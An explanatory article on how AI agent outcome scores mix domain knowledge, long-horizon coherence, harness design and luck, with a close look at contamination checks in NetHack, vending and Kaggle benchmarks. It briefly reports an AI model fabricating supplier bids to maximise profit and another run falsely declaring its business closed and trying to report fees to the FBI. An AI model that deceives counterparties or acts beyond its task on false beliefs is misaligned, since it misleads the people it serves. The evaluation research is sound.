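# Separating domain knowledge, long-horizon coherence and luck in the outcome scores of AI agents

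## What an outcome score mixes together

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A language-model agent puts such a model in a loop: software shows the model the current state of some environment, the model replies with an action, the software carries out the action and shows the model the result, and this goes on until the task ends or the budget runs out. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe the simplest agent in about these terms, as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools on the basis of its earlier steps and its objective. Everything in the loop other than the model is the harness: the prompts, the tools, any memory the model can write to, the interface to the game or website, and the code that decides when to stop. (Anthropic, in its engineering guidance, also writes of an "evaluation harness", meaning the infrastructure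 that runs a whole test and records each step. That is a different thing.)

An episode is one play of the environment from start to end, such as one game or one simulated year of business. Many environments draw part of their content at random when an episode begins. The seed is the number that fixes this draw, so two episodes with the same seed have the same random content, such as the map in a game. Researchers also use "seed" more loosely to mean a repeated attempt. For example, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports results over three seeds, meaning that the agent attempted each task three times.

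An outcome score measures what an agent achieved in an environment, such as the depth it reached in a dungeon or the money it made. Many tests of language models instead mark each answer right or wrong, and many agent tests only record whether the agent's code passes the checks. Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

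*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), a suite of six games for testing agents, uses all-or-nothing scores of 0 or 100 per episode in three games and graded scores in the other three. Graded scores capture partial progress, so they are useful on tasks that no agent finishes. They are also harder to interpret, because an agent can reach 40 out of 100 in many ways.

An outcome score also doesn't show how an agent behaved. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a simulated vending business while fabricating supplier bids.

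### Four environments

NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every game, and death is final. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and climb back out, which can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Evaluators score how far the character got. Paglieri and colleagues use a measure called progression, which takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the character reached, converts each into a human player's chance of winning from there, and uses the higher chance.

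Minecraft is an open-world block game about gathering and building. Players make their first tools from wood, use those to mine stone, then use stone tools to mine iron and later reach diamond. Tests usually score an agent by which items in this sequence it makes. Crafter, a simpler grid game based on the same idea, is one of the six games in the suite from Paglieri and colleagues, who count milestones such as finding a new resource or crafting a tool.

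The best-known simulated shop is Backlund and Petersson's vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by e-mail, sets prices and keeps the machine full. Its score is its final net worth, including cash and unsold goods. A later version scores only the money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the makers estimate that a strong human strategy would bring in roughly $63,000.

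The website Kaggle hosts competitions in which teams train predictive models on a common dataset and are ranked on a leaderboard. Chan and colleagues turned 75 finished competitions into a test by grading an agent's submissions themselves and checking where each would have placed among the human teams. Their main score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. In a competition with more than 1,000 teams, a medal requires a place in the top 10%.

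*MLE-World* (2026) scores a submission by the percentage of leaderboard entries it beats rather than by medals, because 12 of its 17 tasks never produced a gold medal and a single task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all the golds. But where human scores bunch together, a small difference in score can change the percentile a lot. On an English text-normalisation task, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

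### What goes into the number

Domain knowledge means the facts and strategies about the environment that the model learned in training. Examples are the fact that rotten food can kill a NetHack character and a method that past Kaggle winners published. It excludes what the agent learns during the run, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its best run at the vending machine, worked out from its sales records that weekends were busier. It also excludes information the harness supplies, such as a manual that the evaluator pastes into the prompt.

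Long-horizon coherence means keeping goals, state and plans consistent over many steps, and recovering after errors. Backlund and Petersson found that failing runs of the vending machine task tended to go wrong at the same point: the agent read an expected delivery date in an e-mail, tried to restock that morning, and got an error because the goods would arrive later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The run failed because the model kept acting on a false belief about its own situation, not because it lacked specialist knowledge about vending machines.

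Luck is the part of a score that would change if the same model ran again with the same harness, rules and budget. Some of it comes from the environment, which may generate an easy map or a hard one. Some comes from the model, which usually picks its words partly at random and so may act differently even on an identical map. Of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs on the vending machine task, one ended with a high net worth and the other four failed within days without a sale.

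That spread reflects both coherence and luck. How often an agent collapses depends on its coherence, but luck determines which runs in a particular set of five collapsed, and therefore the average the evaluator recorded.

People forget that an outcome score also depends on the harness. Chan and colleagues ran one model, GPT-4o, in three harnesses on the same 75 competitions, and it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. The best of the three, AIDE, was built for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until 24 hours have passed or it has tried 500 solutions. In the other two, the agent tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. A reader who saw only the 8.7% might credit GPT-4o with persistence that came from the harness.

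Newer harnesses still affect scores, but unevenly across tasks. Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, compared their own company's harness with plain use of the model on 53 health tasks. The harness raised the aggregate score by 19.89 points, but the median task came out 1.46 points worse, so the gain came from a minority of tasks. The harness also cost about seven times as much to run.

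Outcome scores also reflect interface limits, which are failures to perceive the environment or issue actions rather than failures of knowledge or planning. In the text-adventure part of the suite from Paglieri and colleagues, the Gemini models scored 0% because Google's interface kept flagging harmless game text as unsafe and returning nothing. That zero was included in Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall average. In a puzzle game from the same suite, adding a picture of the board to the written description cut GPT-4o's score from 33.66% to 18.62%, although the puzzles were no harder and the model's knowledge of them had not changed.

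An interface failure can be hard to distinguish from a lapse of coherence. In o3-mini's worst vending run, the model stopped issuing tool calls in the required format and instead wrote sentences announcing them, for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Although this looks like an interface failure, it was probably a lapse of coherence, because the model had used the same tools correctly earlier in the run and the interface had not changed. An evaluator needs the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, to tell the difference.

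### One early death, four explanations

Suppose an agent playing NetHack dies from eating something rotten on the first dungeon level, before it has gained any experience. Its progression is 0%, because the scale starts at that point.

A model may eat rotten food because it lacks the knowledge that such food is dangerous. The evaluator can check this by asking the model. The check matters because Paglieri and colleagues found models that ate rotten food even though they could name the danger when asked.

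The model may have known the rule but lost track of the facts. It may have killed a monster, gone exploring, come back hungry and treated the old carcass as fresh. That would be a failure of coherence, and more knowledge of NetHack would not fix it.

The harness may instead have dropped information the model needed. In their standard set-up, Paglieri and colleagues showed the model only the last 16 observations. If the monster died 17 moves ago, the message that reported its death is no longer in the prompt, so the model can't consult it. The interface could also have caused the death more directly. NetHack asks the player to choose an item to eat by typing a single letter, and an agent that picks the right food but types the wrong letter can still die.

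Outcome scores also depend on chance. In NetHack, eating rotten food may cause blindness or hallucination and only sometimes death. An agent that dies this way might have survived the same mistake in another game and gone down three more levels.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the 0% is compatible with all of them. More than one can also be true of a single death, which makes it hard to divide a score among them.

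### Why the parts do not add up

The effects of knowledge, coherence, the harness and luck on an outcome score depend on one another, so the score isn't a simple sum of their contributions. In NetHack, knowing how to cross a river of lava deep in the dungeon doesn't help an agent that starves on the second level. Two models that both die on the first level get the same score, even if one could recite the NetHack wiki and the other has never heard of the game. An evaluator would be wrong to conclude that knowledge does not matter in NetHack. Neither model survived long enough for knowledge to affect its score, and knowledge might matter a great deal once somebody improved the agent's memory.

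Coherence also adds little to the score without domain knowledge. In the vending machine task, GPT-4o mini sold 473 units on average, against 344 for the one human who tried it, but finished with a net worth of $582 to the human's $844. Its steady ordering and restocking gained it little because it set its prices too low. In the closed-business run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, whatever the model knew about pricing soft drinks earned nothing because it never put any in the machine.

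A statement such as "40% of this score is domain knowledge" has no fixed meaning, because the share depends on how good everything else was when it was measured. An evaluator can measure how much the score changes when one ingredient changes and the others stay the same, but the result applies only to the agent and environment tested.

### Three claims

The purpose of an outcome score determines which factor an evaluator should hold constant. People use these scores to support three different claims, often without saying which.

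One use of an outcome score is to measure what a particular system delivers. A company that wants an agent to run its vending machines or forecast its sales does not care whether the agent succeeds through memory or planning. The score should include the effects of domain knowledge and the harness, because the company would be buying both. This use requires enough repeated runs for luck to average out and an exact description of the system. Chan and colleagues recorded medals for OpenAI's o1-preview in 16.9% of competitions when it ran inside the AIDE harness. They recommend that anyone reporting a score on their test also state the harness, the hardware, the running time and whether the agent had internet access.

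Another question is how well the model plans when knowledge is equal. Answering it requires the same harness and the same knowledge for every model. An evaluator can give every agent the full rules, or can choose tasks whose individual steps are so easy that special knowledge matters little. Backlund and Petersson chose easy steps, reasoning that simple but long-running work would isolate coherence better than difficult work. They partly succeeded, as GPT-4o mini's prices show. Paglieri and colleagues accept new models and new prompting strategies as separate kinds of submission. This helps separate the model from the software around it, but a model's own score still mixes its knowledge with its coherence.

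Comparing the agent with people does not equalise knowledge either. The person who ran the vending machine had no prior knowledge of the task, and Chan and colleagues point out that agents entering old Kaggle competitions have newer methods than many of the original contestants had.

The last claim is about how well the model learns something new, and some researchers think only this should be called capability. Testing it requires an environment that the training data cannot have covered, such as a game written for the test or a known game with altered rules, and the evaluator has to check whether the agent improves as it plays. Giving the agent the full manual is a sound control for comparing planning, but it would spoil this test by revealing what the agent is supposed to discover. An unfamiliar game is of little use to the company with the vending machines, which wants to know how the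 agent will do at a job that the model may have read about at length.

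## Checking what the model already knows: Kaggle, business and market data

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model's domain knowledge by questioning it directly before running any agent. This takes almost no compute, whereas a single pass through the 75 Kaggle competitions of Chan and colleagues, at 24 hours each, takes 1,800 GPU hours.

Contamination occurs when a test's own material gets into the training data. According to a review of 55 studies cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), no detection method works reliably across all kinds of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. An evaluator therefore runs several checks and needs to know how each one fails.

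### Asking the model directly

The evaluator first shows the model the opening screen or the task description, with the title removed, and asks the model to identify it. Then the evaluator gives the name and asks for the rules.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, took the second step for two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and bluff about them. In Cleanup, they gather apples but must also clean a shared river, or the apples stop growing. To find out whether their agents' behaviour came from training data about these games, Zeng and Rudzicz asked twelve models to describe such things as the deck, the possible actions and the best strategy, and told them not to invent anything.

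Eight open-weight models answered that they knew neither game. Of the other four, GPT-4.1 described a different card game about drinks when asked about Liar's Bar, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answered that they did not know it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed uncertainty about the rules. All four described the older published version of Cleanup, which agents play from pixels, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz had rewritten the game as text. Two of the four answered that a player hit by the "zap" action stays frozen for 25 steps, but the rewritten game freezes the player for five.

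This result is useful and took only a handful of model calls, but the wording of the questions affects the answers. A model told not to guess may say it doesn't know something it partly knows. The Cleanup question also mentioned the game's research suite, which gave the models a clue. The 25 steps show that prior knowledge can also hurt, because an agent that trusts its memory over the prompt will misjudge when its rival can move again.

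An evaluator can estimate how much the model already knows with a quiz that has checkable answers, with some questions on rules and some on strategy. If *s* is the share the model gets right and *g* the share that blind guessing would get right, the estimate corrected for guessing is (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). A model that answers 28 of 40 four-choice questions correctly has *s* = 0.70 and *g* = 0.25, so the estimate is 0.60. A few questions about rules that don't exist will show how readily the model makes up answers.

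Quizzes can mislead in both directions. A model may recite a rule and then break it in play, as the NetHack agents did with rotten food. It may also use knowledge that it never states. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example of unstated knowledge from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by tests that the agent can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't mention vocal ranges, which the hidden tests check. When the researchers wrote the opening words of Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning to make it list its instructions, it listed all four ranges.

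The model stated at least one such hidden rule in 34 of 66 cases when prompted this way, but in only 9 of 63 while solving the tasks normally. Someone who read only the transcripts of normal runs would have missed most of this knowledge. Any one match is weak evidence, because vocal ranges are in harmony textbooks and an automatic judge counted the matches. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is better evidence. Kimi K3 stated hidden rules in 6 of 66 cases when prompted and 1 of 63 when not.

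The evaluator has to change the remembered detail to find out whether the agent acts on what it remembers. In an earlier audit, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

### Completing and predicting known texts

Another approach is to test whether the model can continue a text it should not have seen. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and writes the rest exactly, it has very likely seen the question in training.

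Some half-sentences are easy to finish even for a model that has never seen them. The procedure in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids this problem by never showing the model any part of the target question. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and one question from a test set, switched off the signals that normally end a reply, and let it keep writing after its answer. They then searched the output for other questions from the same test, and counted one only if the wording, options and reference answer all matched. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems in this way, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

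We can use a count like this to correct a score. The researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong and recomputed each model's average over 20 tests. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first to last of the four models they compared. The adjusted score is a lower bound on ability, because a model can solve a problem it has also memorised. On HumanEval, for example, the adjustment leaves ERNIE with 3.66%, which is implausibly low as a measure of what it can solve.

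Exact matching also can't catch a paraphrase, a half-remembered solution or a strategy the model picked up from a forum. It works best on raw models, but outsiders can usually reach only the finished assistant. Developers can search the training data itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 by looking for shared runs of 13 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that this requires the whole training corpus and can miss rephrased text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists canary strings among the alternatives. These are unique random strings that a test's makers put in its files, so a model that can complete one has almost certainly read those files. Failing to complete it shows much less, because the model may have read a copy that left the string out, such as one on a blog.

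A subtler measure is how probable the model finds a text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to documents it saw in training. The average of those probabilities measures its familiarity with the document. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, its familiarity score is 0.6. This measure can detect exposure too weak for the model to recite the text. But formulaic writing scores high whether or not the model has seen it, so the evaluator needs to compare the score with those of similar texts written after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends.

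### Comparing old tasks with new ones

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier tasks, memory may explain the gap. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) made this comparison for competition mathematics and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All the models did better on the older International Mathematical Olympiad problems. On some other contests the effect was mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varied from year to year. Only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, were recent enough to be new to all three models.

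A second model whose cutoff falls before both groups of tasks can help separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. Suppose model A, whose cutoff lies between the two groups, scores 60 on the old tasks and 45 on the new ones, while model B, for which all the tasks are new, scores 40 and 32. B's 8-point drop can't come from memory, so it can be used to estimate how much harder the new tasks are. A dropped 15 points, which leaves 7 that memory might explain. The estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is often doubtful when one model is much stronger.

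### The Kaggle checks on GPT-4o

A model may remember solutions to Kaggle competitions, because winners describe their methods in public and many contestants publish their code. It may also have seen the test answers for old competitions. Kaggle often keeps the original answers secret, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and anyone could have downloaded those answers for years. In their early experiments, a base version of GPT-4 reproduced several rows of Kaggle's *Titanic* dataset when given the first few.

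MLE-bench first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. The measure was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of the main competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically winners explaining their approach. This was compared with the agent's score, on a scale from Kaggle's sample submission to the gold-medal threshold. The agent did not score higher on more familiar competitions.

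That is only partly reassuring. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) found that models did worse on multiple-choice items they had memorised than on items they had not, so the lack of a positive correlation does not show that memory is absent or useless. Also, if the most discussed competitions attracted the strongest teams, their gold thresholds would be higher, which could cancel out an advantage from memory.

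Chan and colleagues then rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to make the competitions harder to recognise, and ran GPT-4o on them ten times in the AIDE harness. It won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions. The standard errors were 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 points. These results are compatible with a true loss of up to roughly 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the original score.

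The rewriting also left identifying details in place. In the published example, a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms, the new version drops the host universities, the prizes, the dates and all mention of Kaggle, but keeps the column name `scalar_coupling_constant` and the file name `mulliken_charges.csv`. A model that had read the winners' posts could recognize the competition from these names without the title. The experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't depend on the competition's name or presentation, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's methods came from those posts.

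The plagiarism check used a program called Dolos to measure the overlap between the code of each medal-winning submission and the 50 top public notebooks for that competition. Dolos ignored variable names and compared runs of 23 tokens. No submission passed the 60% similarity that would have triggered a human review. This rules out wholesale copying, but the check would miss a winner's plan rewritten in new code. A separate tool searched the logs for agents that had written their predictions by hand instead of training a model, and human reviewers judged everything it flagged to be a false alarm. The researchers had also meant to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the interface kept blocking its output as recitation.

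Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had a minimal effect on GPT-4o's results, but they did not extend this conclusion to later models. Contamination is a greater concern now that models are being trained on recorded solutions to Kaggle-style tasks, as *MLExpert* (2026) describes. In that paper's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview won medals in 63.6% of attempts on the 22 easiest competitions, compared with 34.3% for o1-preview in 2024. The two models also ran in different harnesses. The contamination checks would have to be repeated on the newer model to determine how much of the increase comes from having seen more of Kaggle.

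### New and running competitions

The agents that Chan and colleagues tested won few medals on competitions that ended after 2022. Memorization of older competitions could explain this, but so could difficulty, since more recent competitions are often harder.

*TML-Bench* (2026) uses only competitions that opened from late October 2025 onwards, tests models with earlier stated cutoffs, and turns off internet access. If the developers' cutoff dates are right, this controls for memory of the particular competition about as well as an outsider can. But its main scores are scaled so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0 for each competition and time limit, so they rank the models on new tasks without showing whether any model did worse on them than on old ones.

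Ongoing competitions are a stronger check, because nobody has yet published the winning solution. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini in eight of them and submitted its predictions directly to Kaggle. On average it ranked above 92.6% of human competitors, and its places ranged from 4th of 1,966 teams at best to 22nd of 167 at worst. All eight places would have earned medals under Chan and colleagues' thresholds, whereas the same agent won medals in 36% of the 75 old competitions.

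If the agent relied mostly on remembering old solutions, we would expect the opposite. Still, the eight competitions were a different and perhaps easier set, and the leaderboard ranks could still change. The agent could also read other contestants' public code. Human entrants can too, so the ranking is fair as a contest, but some of the credit belongs to the authors of that code.

An agent can also find information about the test competitions during a run, which the model's training cutoff does not prevent. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) notes that agents with web search are not reported to be limited to material about other tasks, and that some developers exclude the target competitions by name, which misses later editions of the same series. The 75 test competitions include the 2020, 2021 and 2022 editions of one series, Herbarium. *Toward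 Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) prepared its agent with 407 Kaggle competitions outside the 75. Whether that exclusion is enough depends on how many of the 407 are closely related to those in the test.

Contamination matters less when the comparison is between two harnesses that use the same model. *AgentGA* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have seen full solutions to some of its test competitions, and presents its scores as what the system achieves with whatever the model already knows. Both harnesses in its main comparison use the same model, so both start with the same knowledge of those solutions. One harness might still get the model to recall more of them, for instance by asking for many more attempts.

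### What a model brings to a simulated shop

A simulated shop has no winning solution to memorize, so the relevant knowledge is more general, such as what a can of cola usually costs, which snacks sell in offices, and whether people buy more cold drinks in hot weather. How much this helps depends on where the simulator's customer behavior comes from.

In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 20 vending machines with a catalogue of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. Shi and colleagues estimated each product's popularity from six months of a real vending company's sales records, covering 220,128 units, so an agent that already knows which products people like will stock better from the first day. Other settings are not based on sales data. Shi and colleagues chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves and did not test it against data, so a model with perfect knowledge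 of how real customers respond to a price rise might be wrong about the simulated ones.

Four of their five agents finished below a simple rule-based program. That doesn't show that the models lacked business knowledge, because an agent can also score poorly by collapsing during a run, as happened in Backlund and Petersson's vending runs.

As a quick test, the evaluator can ask the model to rank the catalogue by expected sales and price each item before it gets any feedback, and then compare the answers with the simulator's hidden values. Anything the model gets right at that stage came from training or the prompt. This check matters more if the simulator's makers had a language model invent the demand figures, because an agent built on a similar model may make the same guesses.

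Fictional goods remove some of this knowledge, because the model has no remembered price or reputation for a made-up drink. The agent can still infer a price from the drink's wholesale cost, and it still knows that people like cold drinks in summer. To test how much the agent relies on such general knowledge, the evaluator has to change the pattern of demand so that customers no longer behave as the model expects.

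Suppose a drink costs the shop $1, usually sells for $2, and sells 100 units at that price. Let unit sales at price *p* be 100 × (*p*/2)^−*e*, where *e* is customers' sensitivity to price. With *e* = 2, the most profitable price is $2, so an agent that remembers the usual price earns the maximum of $100. If the evaluator changes *e* to 4, the best price drops to about $1.33, at which the shop sells about 506 units and earns about $169. An agent that sticks to $2 still sells 100 units and earns $100, or 59% of what was available. An agent that experiments with prices would find that a lower price earns more.

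Raw profit would not have shown this, since the agent made $100 in both worlds. The evaluator should divide each profit by the highest profit achievable in that world before comparing them. Even then, a low score after the change shows only that the agent relied on the usual price and failed to correct it. The agent may not have experimented for long enough, which reflects its coherence as much as its knowledge.

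### Prices the model may remember

A trading backtest replays past market data and lets an agent buy and sell as if it did not know what came next. But a language model's training data may cover the period being tested. If the data includes reports that a company's shares collapsed in a particular spring, a decision to sell the previous winter will look like foresight even if the model was relying on memory.

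The evaluator can use the same probes here, asking for an index's closing level on given dates or whether a share rose in the month after a certain earnings report. Removing names and dates from the data helps only if the model can't infer them, so the evaluator should show it the disguised data and ask which company it describes. A model that can't answer any of these questions can still favor the right trades, because a vague association between a company and a bad year is enough to influence a trade.

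Markets are so noisy that comparing an agent's returns before and after its cutoff takes far more data than anyone has. Suppose an agent beats the index by 10 points a year before its cutoff and by 1 point afterwards. If its yearly result relative to the index typically varies by 15 points (one standard deviation) through chance alone, the difference between one year on each side has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so a gap of 9 could easily be due to chance. For 9 points to equal two standard deviations, the evaluator would need about 22 years on each side, and a current model has perhaps one year after its cutoff. Many small, independent trades would shorten the time needed, but trades in the same market in the same month are seldom independent.

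An evaluator can avoid the wait by altering past episodes. If a company missed its targets and its shares fell, the evaluator rewrites the episode so that the company beat its targets and the shares rose. An agent that trades on the news in front of it should do about as well on the rewritten episodes as on the real ones. An agent that trades on memory will keep selling and do worse than chance, because the evaluator has reversed the outcomes the agent remembers. The rewritten reports have to be believable and their numbers have to agree with one another. Otherwise, a lower score may only mean that flawed reports confused the agent.

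## NetHack: much recalled knowledge, little progress

A model may already have seen the answers to a Kaggle competition, but it can't have memorised a NetHack dungeon, because every run generates a new one. It has probably read a great deal of advice on how to play, though. New players often rely on the NetHack Wiki, and according to Paglieri and colleagues the game can still take them years to master. Language models can repeat much of this advice when asked. In 2024 they made almost no progress in the game itself, though what that means depends partly on how evaluators measure progress.

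### How progression is built

NetHack's built-in score rises when the player kills monsters, identifies objects, eats, collects gold or wins. Paglieri and colleagues rejected it because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. An agent could also raise its score by collecting gold on the upper levels without getting closer to the amulet.

Their replacement, progression, comes from a dataset of recorded human games. For each game they noted the deepest dungeon level the player reached, the highest experience level (a number that rises as the character kills monsters and grows tougher), and whether the player won. They then proceeded as follows:

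1. For each dungeon level, find the share of players who reached it and went on to win.
2. Do the same for each experience level.
3. Set the starting point, dungeon level 1 and experience level 1, to 0%, and set winning to 100%.
4. Look up the agent's deepest dungeon level and highest experience level on these two curves, and record the higher percentage.

Progression is max(*p*D(*d*), *p*X(*x*)), where *d* is the deepest dungeon level, *x* is the highest experience level, and *p*D and *p*X are the two curves.

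Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 recorded players reached dungeon level 10 and 80 of them won, so reaching that level is worth 8%. Another 5% value comes from experience level 8, which 1,600 players reached and 80 of them won. An agent that reaches both levels scores 8%, the higher of the two. An agent that runs down nine flights of stairs past everything dangerous, still at experience level 2, also scores 8%.

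The second agent's real chance of winning is far below 8%. Most people who get that deep have strong characters and decent equipment, and the curve reflects their chances. Because only the higher percentage counts, being far too weak for that depth doesn't lower the agent's score. Other agents score through experience by staying near the surface and killing easy monsters. A reader who sees only "8%" can't tell which kind of game the agent played.

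Dungeon depth is a rough measure of progress. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, a 2026 paper on agents that use skills written as code, notes that players backtrack and enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. An agent deep in the Mines may have to climb back to the main dungeon to go further, but the depth it reached there still raises its score.

Averages over a few runs are also easy to misread. Paglieri and colleagues ran each model five times and reported a standard error, an estimate of how far the average may be off through chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given images as well as text, averaged 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48. The average and standard error of five scores are equal only when four of the scores are zero, so one run scored about 2.4% and the other four scored nothing. In that run, the best of the 2024 study, the character reached dungeon level 3 and experience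 level 4.

OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57% with a standard error of 0.40, which is possible only if at least four of its five runs scored above zero. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the test suite's documentation page, gives GPT-4o 0.37% with a standard error of 0.37, so again a single run accounts for the whole average. o1-preview's average was about four times as high because it made some progress in most of its games. None of its runs beat Gemini's 2.4%.

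### Five questions, three grades

To find out how much of this was due to ignorance of the game, Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about NetHack. The questions covered eating rotten food, overeating (the character may choke to death), climbing the stairs on level 1 (the game ends at once), making a monster invisible (it becomes harder to fight) and praying to an angry god (the god punishes the player).

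Each model got three grades per question: whether its answer matched the NetHack Wiki, whether it recognised that players should avoid the behaviour, and whether the agent avoided it in its own games. The researchers left out the third grade if the situation never came up.

The main finding was a "knowing-doing gap". GPT-4o, for example, reached the right conclusion on all five questions, but as an agent it ate rotten food and left the dungeon by the level 1 stairs. This table uses the published grades to give a count for each question, and treats a partly right conclusion as recognising the danger.

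| Behaviour | Models that faced the situation | Models that did it | Of those, models that had recognised the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Eating too much | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaving by the level 1 stairs | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Making a monster invisible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Praying to an angry god | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 9 |

Rotten food is a clear case of the gap between knowing and doing, because all seven models knew to avoid it and five ate it anyway. Leaving the dungeon is a much weaker case. Four of the six models that did it had reached the wrong conclusion in the quiz, so ignorance explains those four failures well enough. Nine of the 15 failures fit the pattern of knowing and not doing, and three of those nine belong to one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

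Ignorance does not explain every case of overeating. It seems to in the table, where the two models that overate had both failed to recognise the danger, but Paglieri and colleagues also found agents that died from overeating after the prompt had advised them against it.

### What the quiz leaves open

The five questions are flawed because the right conclusion is always to avoid the behaviour. Their wording hints at this, as in "Are there any consequences of eating rotten food in NetHack?" A model that knew nothing about NetHack could get full marks for its conclusions by treating every suggestion as a bad idea. Llama 3.2 11B may have come close to doing this, since it answered four questions wrongly but still reached an acceptable conclusion on two of them. A better quiz would include some harmless behaviour, such as eating a newt the player has just killed.

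The grading is also coarse. The researchers gave each model a single mark by hand for its behaviour on each question, so the table doesn't distinguish an agent that ate rotten food once from one that did so in every game. Each model played only a few games, so it may have avoided a mistake because it died of something else first.

The bigger difficulty is that the quiz and the game test different things. The quiz question includes the fact that the food is rotten. In the game, the agent has to work this out, and it may have lost track of the carcass's age or may never think of the rule, because the game's message doesn't mention it. The harness can also affect the outcome. When a model replied with an invalid action, the software reported the error and carried out a default action, sometimes a step north.

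An evaluator could separate some of these causes by saving the game just before the fatal bite. In a separate conversation, the evaluator would give the model exactly the text the agent had and ask whether the item is safe to eat. If the model answers that it is safe, it has misjudged the situation. If it answers that the item is dangerous, the model had everything it needed during the game and didn't use it. Repeating this for a few dozen deaths would give more evidence about the cause than another hundred quiz questions.

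### The scores in order

The 2024 runs used BALROG's standard agent, which has no tools. The best average score was o1-preview's 1.57%, and seven of the 13 models tested on text alone scored zero in every run.

In January 2026 a hobbyist named Kenny tested language models on NetHack again. Kenny's personal blog, *Vaguely Aligned*, describes years of playing the game without a win and then building a harness, Glyphbox, to see whether current models could do better. Glyphbox finds paths and explores automatically for the model, which can also keep notes. The best of 37 runs with GPT-5.2 reached 12.56%.

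Later, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that gives the agent a complete, searchable record of its game. The best first episode, played by GPT-5.6, scored 25.66%, and the best score after repeated attempts at one dungeon was 40.8%. The paper also reviewed the episodes released on BALROG's leaderboard, where the highest score was 20.61%, from the best of five episodes by GPT-6 Astra.

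| Model | Harness | Runs | Score | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | BALROG's standard agent | 5 | 1.57% | Average |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with images | BALROG's standard agent | 5 | about 2.4% | Best run |
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox | 37 | 12.56% | Best run |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG leaderboard entry | 5 | 20.61% | Best run |
| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG | 10 | 25.66% | Best first episode |
| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG | 10 sets of 5 | 24.5% | Average of each set's best episode |
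| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG | 10 sets of 5 | 40.8% | Best episode in any set |

Agents have made real progress since 2024, with the best single run rising from about 2.4% to more than 20%. On the human curves, roughly one in five players who get as far as the newer run go on to win. But the model, the harness and the number of runs changed together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. A set of 37 runs is also more likely to include a lucky one than a set of five. Dividing 20.61 by 1.57 doesn't show that agents became 13 times better, because 20.61 is a best run and 1.57 is an average.

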